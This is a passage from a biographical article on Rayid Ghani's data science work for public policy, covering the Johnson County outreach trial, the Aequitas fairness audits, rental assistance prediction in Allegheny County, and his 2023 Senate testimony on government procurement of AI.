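The Johnson County project has the best evidence of the three. Robert Sullivan, the director of the county's corrections department, writes that in May 2016 the county, a suburban area near Kansas City, brought DSSG its records on jail, ambulances and mental health care. The three services rarely shared data, so mental health staff might not know that a patient was in jail. The team matched the records, with names and social security numbers disguised, and looked for people with a history of both mental health care and jail who were likely to return to jail within a year.

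The county could reach 200 people a year. Salomon, Bauman and colleagues report in *Reducing Incarceration through Prioritized Interventions* (2017) that 102 of the 200 people the model ranked highest for 2015 returned to jail, a precision of 51%. Picking people who had been in jail during the previous year gave a precision of 40%. In *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach*, Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues (2025) found that 82 of the 100 people ranked highest by a later version of the model returned to jail in the last test year. Ranking people by their number of recent bookings would have identified about 73, so most of that precision was available without machine learning.

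In May 2019 the county began a field trial in which the researchers randomly assigned eligible residents to outreach or to a control group that got only the usual services. Each month the county's crisis team received 100 names from the outreach group: 40 from the top of the risk ranking, 40 from the middle and 20 from the lower part. The team didn't know which part of the ranking each name came from. Staff telephoned each person to offer mental health services and then knocked on the door, until the pandemic forced them to send letters instead. The researchers included the lower-risk people because they suspected that outreach might do little for those with the greatest needs.

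The opposite seems to have happened, because the clearest effects were in the high-risk group. The table gives that group's results over the following year. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if outreach had no effect.

| Outcome | Control group | Estimated effect of outreach | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used county mental health services | 16% | +10.8 points | 0.002 |
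| Arrest in the two largest cities | 24% | −6.0 points | 0.10 |
| Return to jail | 51% | −3.7 points | 0.41 |
| Days in jail | 44.1 | −11.8 | 0.08 |

Outreach clearly got more people into care, but its effect on jail is uncertain. The results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of 5 in the share of people who returned to jail. The trial was too small to settle the question, since reliably detecting a fall of 3.7 points would take nearly 3,000 people in each group, and the high-risk part of the trial had 508 in total. (Rodolfa and colleagues give the size of the whole trial as 3,221 in their text, but their table of unique individuals adds up to 1,523.) The pandemic also made an effect harder to detect by cutting monthly jail bookings by about 40%.

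*Reducing Re-Arrests Through Light Touch Mental Health Outreach*, a study from the same county by Batistich, Evans and Phillips, gives stronger evidence that outreach works. The programme they studied chose people through a screening questionnaire in jail, not the model. After it began, the share of people with signs of serious mental illness who were back in jail within 60 days fell by 7.8 percentage points more among county residents than among non-residents, who weren't eligible. The offer of care may therefore matter more than the method of finding people, and a trial comparing the model with the questionnaire would help test this.

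Rodolfa and colleagues were still working towards regular use of the model when they wrote up the trial. The county has since piloted the same approach for people at risk of overdose or suicide, according to Policy Research Associates.

### Biased records and Aequitas

All these models learn from administrative records, which contain only what an institution noticed and wrote down. A jail booking depends on where the police patrol as well as on what a person did, and a complaint against a Charlotte officer counted only if the department upheld it. The American Civil Liberties Union has long objected to predictive policing as unfair. Jay Stanley, one of its policy analysts, told Chicago Booth Review that "all the same fairness issues" arise when algorithms flag police officers, and that people should review the decisions. He still found the experiments encouraging, because departments had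 lacked good ways to identify problem officers.

Ghani's group largely agreed. Salomon and colleagues conceded that much criminal justice data comes from a biased process and that a model may reinforce the bias. They responded in part by using the predictions to offer help, and in Charlotte a supervisor could overrule the system. The team also wanted to check whether a model made more mistakes about some groups of people than others, and in May 2018 DSaPP released Aequitas, a free toolkit for these fairness audits.

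The user supplies a table with one row per person, containing the model's decision, what actually happened, and attributes such as race, sex or age. For each group, Aequitas calculates four error rates:

- **False positive rate:** the share of people without the outcome whom the model flagged.
- **False negative rate:** the share of people with the outcome whom it missed.
- **False discovery rate:** the share of flagged people who did not have the outcome.
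- **False omission rate:** the share of unflagged people who did.

It then divides each group's rate by the rate of a reference group that the user chooses. Under one common standard, the "80% rule", a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 counts as fair. When groups differ in how common the outcome is, an imperfect model generally can't equalise all the rates, so the user has to decide which matter most. Saleiro and colleagues advise looking at false positives if the action, such as a fine, could hurt people, and at false negatives if it helps them. Early users found the choice confusing, and the group added a decision chart.

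The Johnson County model shows why the choice of measure matters. Among people who did return to jail, it selected white people at a rate 50% higher than others, a gap that Rodolfa and colleagues could close by using a different cut-off for each group. If the model reached 30% of the white people who would return and 20% of the others who would, the false negative rates would be 70% and 80%. Their ratio, 1.14, would pass the 80% rule, but the ratio of the shares reached, 0.67, would fail. When an agency can help only a few people, it misses most of every group, so the false negative rates can be similar even when one group is much more likely to get help.

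Aequitas also treats recorded outcomes as correct. If police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, the audit counts the extra arrests as true cases, and a model that predicts them well may look fair. The toolkit can therefore reveal unequal errors, but it can't correct for the bias in the records that worried Salomon and colleagues.

The original version of Aequitas measured disparities but did not reduce them. *Aequitas Flow* (Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues, 2024) added 15 methods, most of which try to make a model fairer by changing the training data, the training itself or the finished scores. It also includes 11 datasets, tunes the models automatically, and plots accuracy against fairness so users can compare the results. Most of its developers worked at Feedzai, which makes software for detecting financial fraud.

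## Carnegie Mellon since 2019: research, testimony and present role

On August 28, 2019, Carnegie Mellon announced that Ghani would return that autumn to the university where he had studied under Tom Mitchell. *Rayid Ghani, Pioneer in Applying AI to Social Issues, Joins Carnegie Mellon* (Prastien, 2019) gives his title as Distinguished Career Professor. Ghani holds the post jointly in the Machine Learning Department, part of the School of Computer Science, and Heinz College, the university's school of public policy and information systems.

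Ghani brought much of his Chicago work with him, including the DSSG fellowship. Carnegie Mellon's ethics office approved the Johnson County study. By 2020 Kit Rodolfa, his co-founder at Edgeflip, was working with him in Pittsburgh, as were Hemank Lamba and Kasun Amarasinghe. These three and Pedro Saleiro, who had led the Aequitas paper, became his most frequent co-authors. Rodolfa had moved to Stanford by 2024 but kept collaborating with Ghani. According to their 2025 paper on the Johnson County trial, Rodolfa helped build the models, analysed the trial and wrote the first draft, while Ghani conceived the project, supervised the research and raised the money.

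On his website, Ghani says that he now leads the DSSG Lab as well as the fellowship. He also lists an affiliation, without a specific role, with a centre for measuring AI systems that the university runs with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. He seems to have given up his role as co-lead of Carnegie Mellon's Responsible AI Initiative, which he co-founded. He held that role in September 2023, and his website still has "Co-Lead" in a list of affiliations. But according to the biography below the list, he "was" co-lead, in a sentence that uses the present tense for the lab and the fellowship. The biography is probably right, since an old entry in a list is easy to overlook.

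### Fairness and accuracy

Aequitas could show that a model reached one group more often than another. Many researchers assumed that closing such a gap would make the model less accurate, so that an agency that wanted to treat groups equally would reach fewer people in need overall. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) tested this assumption on four problems. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published their study, *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, in 2021.

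| Setting | Outcome predicted | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson County, Kansas | Return to jail within a year | White and non-white residents |
| San Jose, California | Serious safety violation in an apartment building | Neighbourhoods with median incomes above and below $55,000 |
| San Salvador, El Salvador | Dropping out of school | Students much older than their classmates, and the rest |
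| DonorsChoose, a website where teachers ask for donations | Classroom project missing its funding goal | Schools with more and fewer poor students |

The first three came from the group's work with governments. The fourth used public data, so that other researchers could repeat the analysis. In each case, the researchers measured accuracy by precision at the top of the list and fairness by recall, which here means the share of a group's true cases that the list includes. They equalised recall by giving each group its own cut-off:

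1. Rank the people in each group separately, using past cases with known outcomes.
2. Go down the rankings until the list is full, keeping the share of true cases found so far equal in every group.
3. Count how many places on the list each group received.
4. Give each group the same number of places when choosing from a later set of cases, and fill them with its highest scores.

Suppose an agency can help 100 people, and two groups each contain 100 people in need. A single ranking selects 60 people from the first group, 36 of them in need, and 40 from the second, 24 of them in need. Recall is 36% in the first group and 24% in the second, and the precision of the whole list is 60%. If half the people near the cut-off in each group are in need, moving 12 places from the first group to the second removes six people in need and adds six. Recall becomes 30% in each group, and precision stays at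 60%.

The results on the real data were similar. Before the adjustment, the gap in recall was smallest in Johnson County and reached 250% in El Salvador. The adjustment greatly reduced the gaps. Precision never changed by more than one percentage point, and none of the changes was statistically significant (p-values from 0.47 to 0.84). The size of the changes matters more than the high p-values, which are weak evidence on their own because noisy data also produce them. The change was at most five people on Johnson County's list of 500, but it could have been as many as 100 students on El Salvador's list of 10,000.

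The researchers also tried choosing the best model for each group separately. This was no more accurate, and it was worse at equalising recall for Hispanic residents of Johnson County, who made up about 11% of the people ranked. A model tested on so few people can look better than it is.

The example also helps explain why so little accuracy was lost. People near a common cut-off have similar scores, so if a score means the same risk in both groups, swapping a few of them barely lowers accuracy. The loss grows as more places have to move from one group to the other. Rodolfa and colleagues therefore expect a larger loss where an agency can help many more people, or where the model predicts much less accurately for one group. In Johnson County the result held at every list size they tried, but they did not test the explanation directly. They studied only programmes that offer help, and they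 leave open what happens when an agency wants to satisfy several definitions of fairness at once. Their method may also raise legal questions, because an agency using it to correct a racial gap has to apply different cut-offs by race.

In *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021), the same three researchers later compared other ways of reducing bias. Computer scientists had proposed many methods, but few had tried them outside standard test data.

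### Rental assistance in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, helps some tenants facing eviction pay overdue rent. Tenants have to call a helpline or get a referral, join a waiting list and supply documents, and some lose their homes before their turn comes. In 2022 four DSSG fellows, mentored by Rodolfa, began working with the county on a way to find people who needed the money but had not asked for it. Data Science for Social Good's *Reducing the Risk of Homelessness through Prioritized Distribution of Rental Assistance Resources* lists the fellows as Catalina Vajiac, Arun Frey, Joachim Baumann and Abigail Smith.

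*Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting model. It ranks everyone who has a recent eviction case and is not already homeless by how likely they are to use a shelter or other homelessness service in the next 12 months. It then selects the top 100, the most the county can help in a month. The model's roughly 7,000 inputs come from court records and from county and state data on housing, benefits, and physical and mental health.

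The team compared the model with several simple rules on past data. The averages below leave out the months when the government suspended evictions during the pandemic.

| How to choose 100 tenants | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 20% | 22% |
| Logistic regression (a learned weighted sum) | 20% | 22% |
| Most recent use of homelessness services | 15% | 17% |
| Longest wait since a court allowed the eviction | 3% | 3% |
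| Random choice | 2% | 2% |

The rule based on the longest wait represents the county's waiting list. Vajiac and colleagues call their model ten times better than this rule, but it is about seven times better based on the averages. The county could also choose the tenants who were homeless most recently, which takes no machine learning. The model finds only about five more true cases per 100 than that method.

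About 75 people in each monthly group became homeless within a year, and around 50 of them had neither applied for help nor received any. The random forest found 14 of those 50 (28%), while the rule based on recent homelessness found 11 or 12 (23%). Most of the improvement over current practice therefore comes from contacting people who have not applied, which the county could start doing with a simple sorted list.

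The model is also poor at predicting who will become homeless for the first time. Among people who became homeless, it identified 55% of those who had been homeless before but only 4% of those who had not, although the two groups were about equally large. In one month that the team examined, more than 80% of the tenants who received rental assistance under the existing system had never been homeless. Switching to the model would therefore move money from people at risk of first-time homelessness to people who had been homeless before. The team was considering a separate model for first-time cases.

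This time the team wanted the model to reach a larger share of Black tenants in need than of white ones, rather than equal shares, because Black residents are 14% of the county's population but were 60% of those who became homeless. The two best models did this, with recall ratios of 1.34 and 1.14. Under the 80% rule, 1.34 would count as unfair. Both models reached a slightly smaller share of women in need than of men, with ratios of 0.9 and 0.87, which the team said needed more attention.

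An early version of the model looked better than it was. One strong predictor of homelessness was whether the county had a tenant's age on record or had estimated it. But the county added ages to its old records when people later used its services, so the field contained information from after the date of the prediction. This problem, called data leakage, can make the results of a retrospective test far too optimistic.

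To rule out leakage, the team made a list of 100 tenants in September 2022 and waited while the county distributed money as usual. Within a year, 22 of the 100 had used homelessness services, close to the 20% expected from the retrospective tests. Seventeen of the 22 had neither asked for nor received rental assistance. With only 100 people, the true precision could be from about 15% to 31%, so the test is good evidence that the model works on new data but provides little evidence about its advantage over the simple rule.

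There is some evidence that rent money keeps people housed. In a Chicago study that Vajiac and colleagues cite, people who called for help when funds were available were 76% less likely to become homeless within six months than people who called when funds had run out. But the callers had sought help themselves, whereas the model prioritises tenants with histories of homelessness and mental health crises, who may need more than rent money.

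The team planned a field trial to find out. It would draw up one list by the county's method and another with the model, then offer money to a random sample of the people on each. Comparing the tenants who got no money across the two lists would show which list contained people at greater risk. Comparing those who got money with those who didn't within each list would show how much the money helped. The trial would require the county to turn away eligible applicants, so the team also considered comparing people who called on days with and without funds, as the Chicago researchers had.

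No results from such a trial seem to have appeared, though the county has since run a pilot. According to Data-Smart City Solutions' *Data-Driven Models for Eviction Prevention*, Katy Collins, the county's chief analytics officer for human services, said many of the people who received assistance were still housed. Without a comparison group, this is weak evidence that the assistance helped, because even among tenants on the model's list, about 80% did not use homelessness services within a year.

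Erin Dalton, who directs the department, said "Money isn't the deciding factor for why some folks are homeless". She said people at very high risk probably need other kinds of support, while families with children could often stay in their homes with financial help. If she is right, choosing the tenants at highest risk could send rent money to many of the people it helps least. The county would do better to rank tenants by how much the money is likely to help them, but to learn that, it has to compare people who got the money with similar people who didn't.

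### Explaining a model's predictions

A social worker who receives a list of 100 names may want to know why each person is on it. Computer scientists have developed many methods for explaining predictions, and Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, argue that most of them lack a clear purpose. They identify five uses in government, each with its own audience:

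- Developers can find mistakes, such as the leak in the Allegheny data.
- Senior officials can judge whether to trust a model enough to adopt it.
- Front-line staff can spot an unreliable prediction and overrule it.
- Staff can choose a suitable form of help. A police officer whose risk score is high because of a run of stressful calls may need different duties, not more training.
- The person affected can challenge wrong data or learn what would change the decision.

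One explanation rarely suits all five groups. A developer can work with a statistical summary of arrest data that would mean nothing to a police commander. Yet researchers usually test explanations on standard datasets, with paid participants recruited online instead of the staff who would use them. An agency needs to know whether an explanation helps its own staff choose better cases, not just whether participants find it clear and convincing. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa, Saleiro, Ghani and others returned to the design of such tests in a 2024 conference paper.

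### Testimony to the Senate

On September 14, 2023, Ghani testified before the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs on how the federal government should buy AI. According to the hearing transcript, *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* (2024), the chairman, Gary Peters, said that agencies had bought more than half of their AI tools from commercial vendors. Ghani argued that many problems found only after a system is in use could be avoided when it is bought.

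In his written statement, *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement*, Ghani (2023) advised agencies to buy solutions to specific problems rather than "AI". An agency that wants to match unemployed people with training courses, for example, should first ask whether the system will get more of them into work and whether it will widen existing gaps between groups. It should also ask whether the problem needs AI at all.

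He also wanted agencies to state which errors are worse, by how much, and for whom. His example was a system that recommends whether to approve loans. If lending to someone who doesn't repay costs four times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid, a lender can minimize the total cost by refusing anyone whose chance of default is above 20%. If the two errors cost the same, the limit would be 50%. Ghani complained that agencies too often leave the choice of ratio to the developer. He wanted policymakers and the people affected to take part in it.

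Devaki Raj, a former chief executive of the AI company CrowdAI, told the committee that her company had built a model to find remote airstrips used by drug traffickers. The model found every airstrip, but also flagged so many dirt roads that it was of little use to intelligence analysts.

Ghani's next two recommendations were that an agency deploy a system only after a trial shows that it achieves the intended outcomes, and that the agency then keep monitoring the whole process, including the decisions staff make with the system's advice. The Johnson County trial took six years from start to publication and still left the effect on jail uncertain. Applying this standard to every purchase would be slow and expensive, so it makes most sense for systems that affect people's liberty, health or income.

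To make this practical, he proposed standard contract documents in which vendors would report what they designed a system to do, how they tested it, and which people it fails for. Agencies would also compare each system with the human decisions it was meant to improve. He wanted training for procurement staff, expiry dates for systems, and contracts that let an agency take its data elsewhere. He warned against judging software by measures such as how rarely it breaks down rather than by whether it helps people.

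When Senator Richard Blumenthal asked whether companies should have to disclose their use of AI, Ghani said "Absolutely", but added that people also need a way to challenge decisions made with it. He pointed to the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit.

William Roberts, who had run purchasing for the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, agreed that an agency is really buying an improvement to its work, but he described a lighter approach to safeguards. His office had not wanted to scare companies away with strict rules, so it asked them to propose their own plans for meeting the department's principles on responsible AI. He said many of its projects carried little risk, and it was most careful with those involving health or combat. That is a reasonable objection to long requirements for every purchase, although Ghani also said the questions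 should vary with the problem and its possible impact.

The journalist Michael Shellenberger argued instead that the main danger was who controls AI, and accused federal agencies of helping social media companies censor lawful speech. He called for stricter oversight by Congress and for users, rather than governments and large platforms, to control what they see. Senator Rand Paul, the committee's senior Republican, agreed. Ghani's proposals would only partly protect against this danger. They would make an agency state its goals in writing, which could expose a bad one, but a system can pass every test of effectiveness and still serve a purpose that the government should not pursue.

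### Other advice and public statements

Ghani had earlier testified to the House task force on AI about reducing bias in financial services. The recent reports he lists include *Strategies for Integrating AI into State and Local Government Decision Making*, from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, and recommendations on the ethical use of HIV data.

In an interview before the Senate hearing, published as Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Answers*, he said that some policymakers believed AI could solve every problem, others feared it would destroy the world, and the truth was somewhere in between. Two months earlier, in July 2023, he had co-written an opinion article for *The Hill* that called AI "just another technological step". The online profile *Rayid Ghani* quotes the article's argument that talk of AI's awesome power distracts from rules that governments need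 now. But the case for those rules doesn't depend on dismissing the larger dangers, since a government can regulate loan decisions and also prepare for more powerful systems.

He had also argued for binding rules before chatbots became popular, telling *Popular Mechanics* in January 2020 that the Trump administration's AI guidelines were a good start but that more concrete rules had to follow. In April 2025, when the second Trump administration was cutting research funding, he told *The Atlantic* that nobody would seriously claim that recent advances in AI could have happened without American research universities on their present scale.
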